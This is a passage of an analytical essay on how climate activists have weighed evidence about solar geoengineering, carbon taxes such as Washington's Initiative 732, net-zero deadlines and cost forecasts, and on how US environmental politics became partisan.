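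It is harder to say who should decide whether to use solar geoengineering. Temple's *Questa Road Map potrebbe aiutarci a decidere se implementare la geoingegneria solare* quotes Aarti Gupta, a professor of environmental governance who helped launch a campaign against the technology, as saying that the main questions are not technical. No climate model can settle a dispute between a country with deadly summers that wants the planet a degree cooler and a country whose harvests depend on the present rainfall. But the campaign also predicts that nobody could ever govern such a powerful technology fairly. A treaty that the most exposed countries had freely signed would count against that prediction, and anyone who still objected would need another reason.

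The feeling that solar geoengineering tampers with nature is the objection least likely to change with evidence. The Pinatubo eruption may reassure someone who worries about side effects, but not someone who thinks people have no right to dim the sun, because nobody chose the eruption. This objection resembles omission bias. If spraying ruined some harvests but prevented more deaths from heat than the lost food caused, a government would face the dam question on a planetary scale, and some people would refuse to act because they would be responsible for the ruined harvests.

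A rule against altering the climate would also forbid burning coal, and many activists would say they intend that. They could add that interfering a second time does not make up for the first. However, Roberts notes that sulphur pollution from fossil fuels already offsets about 0.5°C of warming. Cleaning up that pollution will therefore warm the planet, so people cannot now avoid changing its temperature by doing nothing.

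Some opponents speak in absolute terms. The Italian campaign site NoGeoingegneria introduced its translation of Temple's article by calling solar geoengineering unjustifiable on ethical and scientific grounds. But nobody has counted how many activists agree. Corry, in *Environmentalism and Geoengineering*, wrote that there were virtually no data on environmentalists' views of geoengineering. He expected them to find it a difficult case, because they are alarmed by the failure to cut emissions but also wary of technical fixes.

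### Testing mitigation deterrence

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) tested whether learning about aerosol injection makes people do less about the climate themselves. They told some members of the German public about it but not others, then let all participants give up money to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about aerosol injection bought more offsets, apparently because the idea alarmed them.

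Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested whether reading about geoengineering changes how people in the United States and England judge evidence on climate change. Before judging the same evidence, some participants read about geoengineering, others about stricter limits on emissions, and a third group about something unrelated. People with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed less about the evidence if they had read about geoengineering. The geoengineering group was also slightly more concerned about climate change than the third group. The researchers argue that people assess evidence more openly when accepting it does not seem to commit them to policies their own side dislikes.

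These results are evidence against the simplest version of mitigation deterrence, in which people hear of a technical fix and relax. They are much weaker evidence about the version that worries campaigners most. Participants heard once about an unfamiliar and rather frightening idea, and their own spending was at stake. An oil company that wants to delay a carbon tax, or a finance minister looking for a cheaper policy, could use aerosols as an argument without feeling reassured by them.

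It will also be hard to learn the answer by watching what governments do. Joshua Elliott, whose organisation ran a large meeting on climate intervention in October 2026, told Heatmap News that existing plans could no longer deliver a safe climate, and called Donald Trump's second election "a nail in the coffin" (*Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). If he is typical, weak action on emissions is driving interest in geoengineering. Countries that cut emissions slowly might then fund the most geoengineering research, even if the research had no effect on their emissions.

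### The organised opposition

Researchers at Harvard planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release a small amount of material into the stratosphere and measure the effects. They first wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. In 2021, Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, objected to the project, and the flight did not go ahead. Harvard later cancelled SCoPEx.

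The Saami Council had reasons to object to the flight even though it would have released nothing and so could not have harmed the climate. The researchers had not asked the Saami before planning it, and a successful test would have brought the next experiment closer. People can reasonably oppose the first step towards something if they expect later steps to be harder to stop, so the objection need not be a case of quantity insensitivity.

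Hundreds of academics have since signed an open letter supporting a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, whose organisers oppose exploring "planetary techno-fixes" as climate policy. The letter calls for an end to public funding and a ban on outdoor experiments. The signatories oppose research as well as use, so their proposals would prevent some findings that might change their minds. But if they are right that no one could govern the technology fairly, those findings would do little good and might tempt someone to use it.

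Mary Church, who runs the geoengineering campaign at the Center for International Environmental Law, argues that nobody can test the effects of solar geoengineering without large-scale, prolonged use, which would turn the Earth into a laboratory. If that were entirely true, no research could show that aerosols were safe enough. Yet Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, also says that decades of research on the risks led hundreds of experts to oppose the technology. If models and small experiments can provide evidence against it, they can also provide evidence for it. She could reply that those who want to alter the climate should bear the burden of proof, so serious doubt is enough to reject the technology, while accepting it would require strong evidence.

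Church's response to a May 2026 working paper from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) raises the same problem. The paper found no scientific support for solar geoengineering as a viable response to climate change, and called for more research. Church welcomes the finding but criticises the call for research, because it could make the technology seem normal. Her position is consistent for someone who expects research to lead to use, but it also means that she accepts the evidence against aerosols while opposing the search for evidence that might favour them.

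Experts disagree about aerosols, so an activist who rejects them is not defying a scientific consensus. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that UNEP repeated its verdict in September 2026. In the same month, the physicist David Keith of the University of Chicago said that 25 years of research had found no "showstoppers", and that the harms of a small, balanced programme appeared small compared with the benefits. Keith, who worked on SCoPEx and has long argued for research, also concedes in *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) that there are legitimate concerns about governance and that no such intervention would be free of harm.

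### Money, bans and shifting positions in 2026

Public money now supports research on both using and policing the technology. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds studies that include small outdoor experiments. In October 2026 the European Union offered €35 million for research on detecting an intervention and tracing who was responsible. Reflective, a non-profit in San Francisco, has listed the studies it thinks governments would need before deciding whether to use aerosols. It estimates that the studies would take about ten years and cost $370 million if researchers coordinated their work, or about twenty years and almost $1.4 billion if they did not.

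Private companies have moved faster than the public debate. Make Sunsets, an American startup, launches balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". By 2025 it had reported releasing about 0.1 tonnes of the gas, roughly a hundred-millionth of what the smaller of Kounta's two programmes would release in a year. Investors in Stardust and other startups expect governments to pay for the technology once the heat becomes unbearable.

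Governments have also begun to restrict solar geoengineering. Two states with Republican legislatures banned it, Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believe aircraft already spray secret chemicals, so opposition does not always come from environmentalists. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on using the technology. Church reports that African ministers have gone further and backed a non-use agreement, which has growing support among Pacific island states. Countries that expect to suffer badly from climate change have the most to gain from fast cooling if it works, so their opposition is especially significant. It may reflect distrust of the countries that would control the aircraft.

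Some environmental groups, however, have become more open to these technologies. Hiar (2026) reports in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* that most environmentalists once considered them taboo, but some mainstream groups now openly call for more research. The Environmental Defense Fund has its own research programme. Green also reports growing interest among environmental groups in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream*. The president of NRDC appeared on the New York panel with Keith, although this does not commit NRDC to anything.

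Tetlock's finding that people will accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as tragic may help explain the change. Supporters of aerosols used to sound as though they were offering a cheap substitute for cutting emissions. Many now present the decision to use them as a choice between two dangers, in a world that will soon pass 1.5°C of warming. But the world has also become hotter, and emissions have not fallen fast enough. Those facts alone could have changed the minds of people who weighed the risks from the start.

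It is also hard to know how many activists have changed their minds. Cynthia Scharf, a former United Nations official, told a workshop in September 2026 that the conversation was shifting "mostly behind closed doors". She was talking mainly about politicians, but campaigners have similar reasons for caution, as did the supporters of nuclear power who kept quiet at climate meetings. An anonymous survey of campaign groups' members and staff might find more support for research than the groups express publicly, or more absolute opposition than their leaders like to admit.

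## How have climate activists treated evidence on the costs of cutting emissions?

At the Kyoto climate conference in December 1997, the United States wanted countries to be able to meet their targets partly by paying for cuts abroad. The political philosopher Michael Sandel objected in the *New York Times* that letting countries buy the right to pollute would be like letting people pay to drop litter, and would weaken the shame attached to spoiling the environment. He also thought it would let rich countries pay to avoid cuts at home, undermining the sense of shared sacrifice that future agreements would need.

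Economists, some of them Sandel's colleagues at Harvard, sent the newspaper scathing replies. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne avoided in India does as much good as a tonne avoided in Ohio. Suppose two factories must each cut 1,000 tonnes, at $10 a tonne for the first and $50 for the second. If each makes its own cuts, the total is $60,000. If the second pays the first to make both sets of cuts, the total is $20,000 for the same reduction. The $40,000 saved could pay for more cuts, so someone who cares only about the climate has a reason to want the trade.

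A carbon tax raises a similar moral question, because anyone who pays it may go on emitting. To someone who thinks clean air is beyond price, both schemes can look like a taboo trade-off. Activists had made this complaint before Kyoto. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Trading away the Earth* (1996) attacked a 1990 American law for creating a legal "right" to pollute. The law let companies buy and sell permits for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution*, a defence of such schemes, lists three objections from environmentalists and philosophers: that pollution is inherently immoral, that money is the wrong measure of nature's value, and that the rich can buy indulgences the poor can't afford. A government could meet the third objection by giving the proceeds to the poor, but this would not answer the first two.

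As part of his argument, Sandel predicts that companies may pollute with an easier conscience once they have paid to do so. When day-care centres began charging parents for late collection, for example, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they were paying for. But sulphur emissions fell under the American permit scheme.

Sandel later softened his view, accepting that emitting carbon dioxide is wrong only in excess, since everyone emits some by breathing out. He still thinks a global market in emissions permits would encourage rich countries to treat nature as a dumping ground for those who can afford it.

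### Washington's Initiative 732

In November 2016, Washington State voted on Initiative 732, which would have created the first carbon tax in the United States. Yoram Bauman, a Seattle economist, had designed it to attract conservatives as well as environmentalists. It was meant to be revenue-neutral, so the state would cut other taxes by as much as the carbon tax raised. According to the environmental think tank Sightline Institute (2016), the tax would have started at $15 a ton, risen to $25 in the second year and then grown 3.5% a year faster than inflation until it reached $100 in 2059.

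At $25 a ton, the tax would have added about 25 cents to a gallon of gasoline. The state expected it to raise around $2 billion in 2019. About $1.5 billion would have paid for cutting the state sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%, a cut that matters most to poor families because they spend a larger share of their income. Another $250 million would have gone to rebates for 460,000 low-income working households, and manufacturers would have received a tax cut worth about $450 million.

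The climate scientist James Hansen and more than fifty scientists at the University of Washington supported Washington State's proposed carbon tax. But Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation’s First Carbon Tax* reports that the only major environmental group to back it was Audubon, a bird conservation group. The Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the local climate group 350Seattle declined to support it. Front and Centered, a coalition of 60 social justice and community groups, campaigned against it, as did oil refiners and other heavy users of energy, who paid for most of the advertising against it.

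Many opponents objected to where the money would go and wanted the state to spend it on clean energy, public transport and the neighbourhoods that suffer most from pollution. Aiko Schaefer, who coordinated Front and Centered, said that pricing carbon and then giving the money away in tax breaks, some of them to corporations, was "not something we could support". The state also predicted that the tax cuts would cost more than the tax raised. Sierra Club (2016) put the shortfall at about $200 million a year, or nearly $80 million on Sightline's estimate. Both were under half a percent of the state's annual budget of roughly $47 billion, but a court had already found the state in contempt for underfunding its schools.

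Others asked who would pay. Jill Mangaliman, who directed the environmental justice group Got Green, said that passing the costs to poor communities and communities of colour "is not acceptable", according to The Seattle Globalist's *Environmental groups split over racial, economic equity in I-732*. Sightline's figures only partly supported the concern that poor households would bear the costs. A working family with two children that qualified for the rebate would have ended up about $1,300 a year better off. About 340,000 low-income households didn't qualify, but most of them would have roughly broken even. A single person earning $15,000 would have saved $82 a year with electricity from Seattle's public utility, which relies on dams, and lost $28 with electricity from a company that burned more coal and gas. A few households might have lost hundreds of dollars.

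Opponents also thought the tax was too weak. Klein (2016), in *The Carbon Tax on the Ballot in Washington State*, pointed to estimates that it would raise gasoline and electricity prices by less than 15% by 2040. Sightline judged the price about right, because $100 to $150 a ton by mid-century roughly halved emissions in several economic models. After the vote, the alliance behind the environmental opposition drafted a plan with a tax of only $15 a ton and no automatic rise above inflation (Carbon Tax Center, *The 2016 Washington state carbon tax referendum*, 2016). The Carbon Tax Center, which had backed the initiative, plainly thought this was inconsistent with calling the initiative's tax too weak. But most of the emissions cuts in the alliance's plan would have come from spending the revenue, so its members could believe that a tax alone was too weak and that a smaller one with investment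 was better.

Some objections had nothing to do with money. The civil rights group OneAmerica, whose reasons appear in The Stand, complained that the measure was drafted without meaningful input from communities of colour. An activist writing for Common Dreams (2016) was angry that a white economist had accused people of colour of "using race and class as political weapons". KC Golden of the non-profit Climate Solutions said that labour and communities of colour had heard promises of benefits flowing down to them before, and "justifiably don't trust that story".

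### Was the carbon tax a taboo trade-off?

Very few of the published objections were to pricing pollution itself. An article in The Urbanist came closest, criticising the choice of a "market approach" that it said had never served poor communities well. That objection is to the approach's record, so a better record could answer it. The Common Dreams activist said that "we will not be bought by cheap tricks", which sounds like refusing a bribe, but went on to call for a carbon price with the proceeds invested in green jobs. Front and Centered's *Voters Reject I-732, ‘Revenue-Neutral’ Approach to a Carbon Tax* also endorsed carbon pricing on those terms.

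These groups supported other carbon prices, which suggests that they meant what they had said. In 2018, Washington voted on a carbon fee that would have paid for clean energy and help for polluted communities, and Sierra Club members collected signatures for it. The Nature Conservancy later campaigned to keep a state law that charges large polluters for their emissions and had by then raised more than $2 billion. Someone with a protected value against selling the right to pollute would have rejected all these schemes. The opponents of Initiative 732 may have held protected values about justice, for instance that no climate policy should leave poor people worse off, but they did not treat a carbon price as taboo.

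The opponents were uneven in their use of evidence. Sightline first estimated that Boeing might gain up to $200 million a year, then cut this to tens of millions when the company released new tax data in October. Klein and the Common Dreams activist both used the lower range in November, although the higher figure would have helped their case more. But both also argued that British Columbia's carbon tax had failed because emissions there had gone up. The tax should be judged against how much emissions would have risen without it, since the province's population and economy were growing. The Common Dreams activist dismissed this kind of reply in advance ("You can explain it away, but that is a fact"), which is the closest any of the opponents' writing comes to refusing to weigh evidence.

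Sierra Club members disagreed. Court Olson, a loyal member, told Seattle Weekly that the state chapter's newsletter had contained false statements, including a claim that the measure could cost the state $900 million over six years. By September, the club was quoting Sightline's lower estimate next to the official one, but it kept its position, saying it was concerned about "any projected revenue cuts". That could be quantity insensitivity, although the club's separate objection about investment could also explain why it didn't change its position.

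The initiative lost with 40.8% in favour, according to Climate XChange's *It's Ideology, Stupid* (2019). An early count put the gap at about 480,000 votes, so supporters would have needed to convert roughly 15% of no voters. The environmental groups probably could not have delivered that many by themselves. The 2018 version had their support and failed too, though oil companies spent far more against it. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2022), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop US Melting the Poles?*, found that conservatives preferred the revenue-neutral tax and liberals preferred the one with green spending. They also forecast that no other state was liberal enough to pass either. Bauman had accused his environmental critics of rejecting a good policy because it was not perfect. The two defeats suggest that both he and his critics overestimated the chances of their own proposals.

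### Protesters and the carbon tax

Campaign statements come from leaders and organisers, and ordinary protesters may think differently. In *Channeling environmentalism into climate policy*, Soliev, Janssen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 119 people at Fridays for Future demonstrations in Germany in November and December 2019. They gave some participants a nudge, a change in presentation meant to steer answers without restricting choice. Participants who received the nudge supported introducing a carbon tax more than those who did not.

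The researchers also scored each protester's general commitment to the environment. Protesters with middling scores were the most likely to respond to the nudge. The most committed may have supported the tax so strongly that their support could hardly increase, or they may have had firmer opinions about it. The nudge's effects also varied by outcome, such as support for policies and people's own intended actions. Because the experiment tested a nudge rather than an argument, it doesn't show whether evidence about costs would change protesters' minds. It does show that protesters for the same cause can disagree about a particular policy, and that some of them have not settled their view of it.

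The German branch of Fridays for Future had itself asked the government for a carbon price earlier that year. The students wanted polluters to pay for the damage they cause, and they took their figure of €180 per tonne of carbon dioxide from a German Environment Agency estimate of that damage.

### Net zero by 2025

Extinction Rebellion's best-known demand was for Britain to reach net zero by 2025. At net zero, a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. In 2019, the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, recommended 2050 and said a much earlier date did not seem credible. The 2025 deadline has passed, and British emissions are roughly half their 1990 level.

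In February 2025, the committee estimated that reaching net zero by 2050 would cost Britain an average of about 0.2% of national income a year, or £4 billion. This is the difference between £26 billion a year of extra investment and £22 billion a year of savings, which come mostly from electric cars and heat pumps costing less to run than the machines they replace. The estimate compares the committee's plan with taking no further action on emissions, and leaves out the climate damage that cutting emissions would avoid. It also assumes that about half of homes have heat pumps and three-quarters of cars and vans are electric by 2040, and that the price of clean technology keeps falling. Because the net cost is much smaller than either the investment or the savings, a modest error in either can change it a great deal. If the savings were 20% lower, for example, the net cost would roughly double,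 to about £8.4 billion.

Nobody can use this figure to work out the cost of meeting Extinction Rebellion's deadline. The committee's plan is cheap partly because people wait until their old equipment wears out before buying clean replacements. If a gas boiler lasts fifteen years, about 40% of Britain's boilers would have worn out between 2019 and 2025 anyway, and owners would have had to scrap the other 60% early. Fitters would also have had to replace boilers two and a half times as fast as usual, with heat pumps that many had not yet learned to install.

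Extinction Rebellion did not publish a costed plan for meeting its 2025 deadline. It wanted a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence and recommend policy, to decide how to meet it. Members based the deadline on how dangerous they thought the climate had become. If they would have kept to 2025 however much hardship it caused, they were showing consequence insensitivity. But a campaigner may also ask for 2025 in the hope of getting 2040. The proposal for an assembly also makes it harder to call the group absolutist, because the assembly's members could have heard the evidence on cost and advised the country to go more slowly.

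### Why the forecasts for solar power were too high

Some cost estimates deserved to be dismissed. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford checked 2,905 projections of how quickly solar power would get cheaper between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the kind of large computer models that governments use to plan climate policy. The average projected fall in costs was 2.6% a year, and the largest was no more than 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year.

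If costs had fallen by 2.6% a year, a solar installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020. Under the most optimistic model, it would have cost at least $54. It actually cost about $20. An activist who ignored the experts and insisted that solar power would soon be cheap was closer to the truth than any of the models.

Way and colleagues explain the fall with Wright's law, under which the cost of a technology drops by a roughly constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If the drop is 20%, five doublings cut the cost by about two-thirds. The cost of solar power therefore depended on how much people bought, and governments that subsidised expensive panels helped make later ones cheap. The subsidies could have been worthwhile even if critics were right about what a panel cost that year.

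An activist still can't safely ignore the next estimate. Coal, gas and nuclear power have not become steadily cheaper in this way. Factories make solar panels by the million, but insulating an old house takes skilled labour, which may not get much cheaper with practice. An activist who was right about solar power may have studied the trend in prices, or she may dismiss any figure that makes climate action look expensive. One way to tell is to check whether she is as doubtful about estimates that suit her, such as a low price for an unbuilt wind farm.

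### Good news and bad news about warming

How much it is worth paying to cut emissions depends on how bad climate change will be, so people who expect little warming may reject costs that people who expect a lot would accept. *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* (Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, 2016) tested how people revise their expectations when the science appears to change.

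The researchers recruited 302 Americans, who were members of the public rather than activists, through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They sorted participants into strong, moderate and weak believers by asking whether humans are changing the climate, whether they supported the Paris climate agreement and whether they considered themselves environmentalists. They told everyone that many scientists expected temperatures to rise by up to 6°F (3.3°C) and asked for their own estimates of the rise. They then asked half to imagine that prominent scientists had found the situation to be much better than previously thought, with a likely rise of 1 to 5°F, and the other half to imagine that it was much worse, with a rise of 7 to 11°F. The table gives the results reported in *How do People Really Think about Climate Change?*, a lecture on the experiment (Sunstein, 2018).

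| Belief in climate change | First estimate | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6.3°F | Down 0.9°F | Up nearly 2°F |
| Moderate | 5.9°F | Down about 1.5°F | Up about 1.5°F |
| Weak | 3.6°F | Down about 1°F | Almost none |

Strong believers changed their estimates about twice as much after bad news as after good news, and weak believers did the reverse. If one person from each group heard both reports and the changes simply added up, the strong believer would end at about 7.4°F and the weak believer at 2.6°F, widening the gap between them from 2.7°F to 4.8°F.

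The effect on what people think is worth paying could be larger still, because many economic models assume that damage rises with the square of the warming. On that assumption, a strong believer would expect about 74% more damage after the bad news but only 27% less after the good news.

Sunstein suggests that people may be protecting their convictions. Good news about the planet is unwelcome to someone who has spent years warning others, because it implies that she worried too much. But unbiased people could also produce these results. Suppose Joe's best guess is 6°F, but he thinks 8°F is much more likely than 4°F. A report of 7°F fits his other beliefs better than a report of 5°F does, so he should change his guess more after a report of 7°F. The researchers recorded only people's best guesses, so they could not rule this out.

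The distance between the news and people's first estimates also matters. Weak believers may have found the bad news incredible because the middle of its range, 9°F, was more than 5°F above their average estimate. Distance doesn't explain the strong believers' responses as easily. Their average was about equally far from the middles of the two ranges, yet they moved roughly three-quarters of the way towards the bad news and only a quarter of the way towards the good. They may have had another reason, such as believing that scientists tend to understate the danger.

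The researchers repeated the experiment without first mentioning 6°F. Strong believers again responded more to bad news (2.3°F against 1.4°F), and weak believers more to good news (1.85°F against 1.4°F). This time the weak believers did respond to bad news, and the strong believers responded more to good news than before. Both groups took account of unwelcome evidence but gave it less weight. Strong believers are the group in this experiment most like climate activists, though activists might have a stronger bias, or a weaker one because they have read more of the science.

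### The reluctance to discuss adaptation

Adaptation means adjusting to a warmer climate, for example by building sea walls or planting crops that survive drought. The better people can adapt, the less damage each degree of warming will do, and the weaker the case for cutting emissions becomes. Campaigners who want deep cuts therefore have a reason to avoid the subject, even if what they would say about it is true.

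Al Gore, later the world's best-known climate campaigner, dismissed adaptation in 1992 as "a kind of laziness, an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". By 2008 he had changed his mind, saying he used to think adaptation took effort away from prevention, but that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. His earlier worry was about mitigation deterrence, and because he gave it up, his opposition to adaptation cannot have been an absolute value.

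*Notes from the other existential risk*, a veteran climate advocate's essay for people in AI safety, says that adaptation was for years close to a taboo word among people who worked on climate change, because bringing it up sounded like giving in. The essay argues that this was a clear mistake, because help with adaptation arrived late in many of the places that needed it most and is still underfunded.

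This is one person's recollection, and nobody seems to have measured how many activists felt the same way. Campaigners were also not solely responsible for the delay. Rich governments had their own reasons to avoid discussing adaptation, since they would have had to pay for much of it in poor countries. In 1992 it was more reasonable to hope that quick cuts in emissions would make most adaptation unnecessary. That hope faded as emissions kept rising, and a coastal town that already floods every winter needs a sea wall whatever happens to emissions.

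## Did the movement's own choices make climate change partisan?

In 1988 the US Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. President Ronald Reagan, a conservative Republican, called it "a monumental achievement". In 1990, more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats told a national survey that the government spent too little on the environment. By contrast, in Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats said that the federal government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 31% of Republicans.

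In 2024, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, set out to explain the change and learn how the AI safety movement could avoid becoming partisan too. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his report, environmentalists and climate scientists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who would still have listened. Fossil-fuel companies then found allies among the Republicans.

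### How far apart the parties are

The 1990 figures come from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about environmental spending since the 1970s. The sociologists McCright, Xiao and Dunlap analysed the answers from 1974 to 2012 and, according to The Society Pages (2014), found a steady gap between the parties until 1990 and a growing one afterwards. Heninger uses the same data but describes a gap of about ten points in the 1970s that closed by the end of the 1980s. In both accounts, the parties separated after 1990, when Democrats' support for spending hardly changed and Republicans' support fell steeply.

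Someone can want less spending without doubting the science, but opinion on the science has split too. The table combines the Pew survey with a Gallup poll from the same month, *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pollution is the main cause of warming, 2001 (Gallup) | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Human pollution is the main cause of warming, 2026 (Gallup) | 90% | 28% | 62 |
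| The effects of warming have already begun, 2026 (Gallup) | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| The federal government does too little on climate change, 2026 (Pew) | 87% | 31% | 56 |

Democrats have moved by 18 points on the question of causes, and Republicans by 24. Republicans also differ by age. In the Pew survey, 48% of Republicans under 30 said the government was doing too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

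Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* that Americans' growing division on many issues can't fully explain the partisan gap on the environment. In a 2023 Gallup poll on 24 issues, the parties were as divided on whether to put the environment before energy development as on any other issue. He also cites a 2021 survey that asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country surveyed. Seven countries, including Britain, France and South Korea, had no significant gap. French and South Korean politics are about as divided overall as American politics, so general polarization doesn't always produce a left-right gap on climate change.

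That agreement may not last. In October 2025 Britain's Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, the law behind the country's emissions targets.

American politicians had also begun to divide over the environment well before 1990. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, studied the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental lobby group, gives members of Congress for their votes. He found that party had mattered more and more to these scores since the late 1970s. If politicians split first and voters followed, environmentalists in the early 1990s had less freedom to choose their allies than Heninger suggests.

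### From the Reagan hearings to Kyoto

Heninger describes two alliances in AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*. The first joined environmentalists and climate scientists to Democratic politicians. When the Reagan administration cut a new centre for climate research, Al Gore, then a congressman, led hearings against the cuts. The second was among environmental groups, which took up climate change as a main cause after the drought and heatwaves of 1988. It gave them something in common, because people who wanted to save forests, clean the air or conserve energy could all present their work as a way to cut carbon dioxide.

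Senator Timothy Wirth, a Democrat, said that acting on global warming would be right even if the theory were wrong, because it would save energy. People who suspected that climate change was a pretext for regulation could have cited his remark as evidence.

In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate and won the endorsement of groups like the Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party politics. The next year his administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It taxed energy rather than carbon, so it covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit very little, but it exempted solar and wind. Industries asked for exemptions too, and each one they won encouraged others to ask. The administration eventually settled for a much weaker tax on gasoline.

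Supporting the BTU tax hurt members of Congress in the 1994 election, when Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years. Heninger acknowledges that other issues, including gun control, also mattered. The Republicans' leader, Newt Gingrich, had once belonged to the Sierra Club.

The second alliance was between fossil-fuel companies, conservative think tanks and scientists who doubted the mainstream view. In 1989 a group of energy and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. Such companies had not strongly favoured Republicans before. The first sceptical publication by a major conservative think tank appeared in 1991, and for several years nearly all such publications came from one organisation, the Marshall Institute. Sceptical publications became common only in 1996 and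 1997.

Heninger's main evidence that environmentalists missed an opportunity is that most conservative think tanks had not yet taken a public position on climate change during those five or so years. But think tanks that had said nothing about the issue weren't necessarily open to persuasion.

In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against joining any climate treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol, which Gore flew to Japan to rescue, was such a treaty. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. Surveys before and after the public debate over Kyoto found about the same overall support for action, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans had moved away from it.

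### Did taking sides help the cause?

Heninger argues that the partisan fight won neither more supporters nor more laws, gains that might have led some campaigners to accept it. In the General Social Survey, overall support for environmental spending fell as the parties moved apart, although he notes that support for government spending in general was also falling. In Gallup's questions on global warming, support stayed roughly level from 2001 to 2021.

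The latest figures fit his argument less well. In March 2026, 44% of Americans told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming, close to the highest share since 1989, while Republican worry fell to a record low of 6%. Democrats and independents have become much more worried since 2017. The widening partisan gap evidently did not stop overall concern from rising, though it may not have caused the rise.

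To see whether partisanship affected legislation, Heninger counted major environmental laws and amendments since 1945. Congress passed far more in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s than in later decades. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but it never ratified four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents have since alternately joined and left climate agreements.

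Congress might have passed fewer laws anyway, because it had already passed basic laws on air, water and endangered species. A count of laws also gives a small amendment the same weight as the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which put hundreds of billions of dollars into clean energy. Democrats passed that act without any Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its tax credits early. So one party can pass a very large climate law by itself, but its opponents may not keep it.

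Heninger's account also covers only the United States. The climate movement's record in Congress is a poor guide to what it has achieved worldwide, given Britain's emissions cuts and the fall in the price of solar power.

### Activists, industry and party leaders

*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, written in the style of an academic referee's report, accepts that the parties separated but not Heninger's explanation. The reviewer found little evidence that Republicans and conservative think tanks were still receptive in the early 1990s, and none that environmentalists worked only with Democrats. Heninger reaches his explanation by ruling out others one at a time, which is risky when a political change has many possible causes. He also never works out in detail what environmentalists should have done and what would have followed. The reviewer complains that Heninger seems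 to think they could have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore".

The reviewer suggests that a split may have been inevitable, because environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had opposing interests and each side was strong enough to win over a major party. On this view, they clashed in the 1990s because governments were then proposing the first policies that would seriously reduce the companies' profits. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have supported serious action. The opposing interests would also explain why Gore's hearings in the 1980s did not divide the public, since research funding threatened nobody's business.

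McCright, Xiao and Dunlap also emphasise the role of the movement's opponents. In their account, the gap grew as conservative foundations, think tanks and political leaders organised to challenge the idea that environmental problems were real. *Climate Change Denial and Skepticism*, a literature review, traces denial further back, to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-twentieth century.

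Heninger agrees that the companies' and think tanks' choices were "more blameworthy than the choices of environmentalists". He replies in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that he concentrates on the movement because other activists can control similar choices. This is a good reason to study the movement, but it doesn't show that different choices would have kept climate change from becoming partisan.

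Some research supports a version of Heninger's argument in which politicians are the main actors. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became sceptical largely in reaction to what Democratic leaders said. In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, they add that conservative news outlets were more mixed on climate change than people usually assume, and that Republicans mostly heard warnings and calls for action from politicians they already opposed. The University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* (2020) similarly reports that partisan voices came to dominate climate coverage over thirty years. If this is right, Gore may have put some Republicans off climate policy by campaigning for it. But environmental groups did not control how often the news featured him, and he would probably have talked about the climate whether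 or not they also had Republican allies.

Republicans may also react to which party holds the presidency. The sociologists Johnson and Schwadel find, in Washington State University's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House*, that Democrats consistently support environmental spending, while Republicans turn against it under Democratic presidents because they expect those presidents to go too far. That could account for part of the fall in Republican support under Clinton, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between the parties kept widening under George W. Bush.

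### Why better-informed people disagree more

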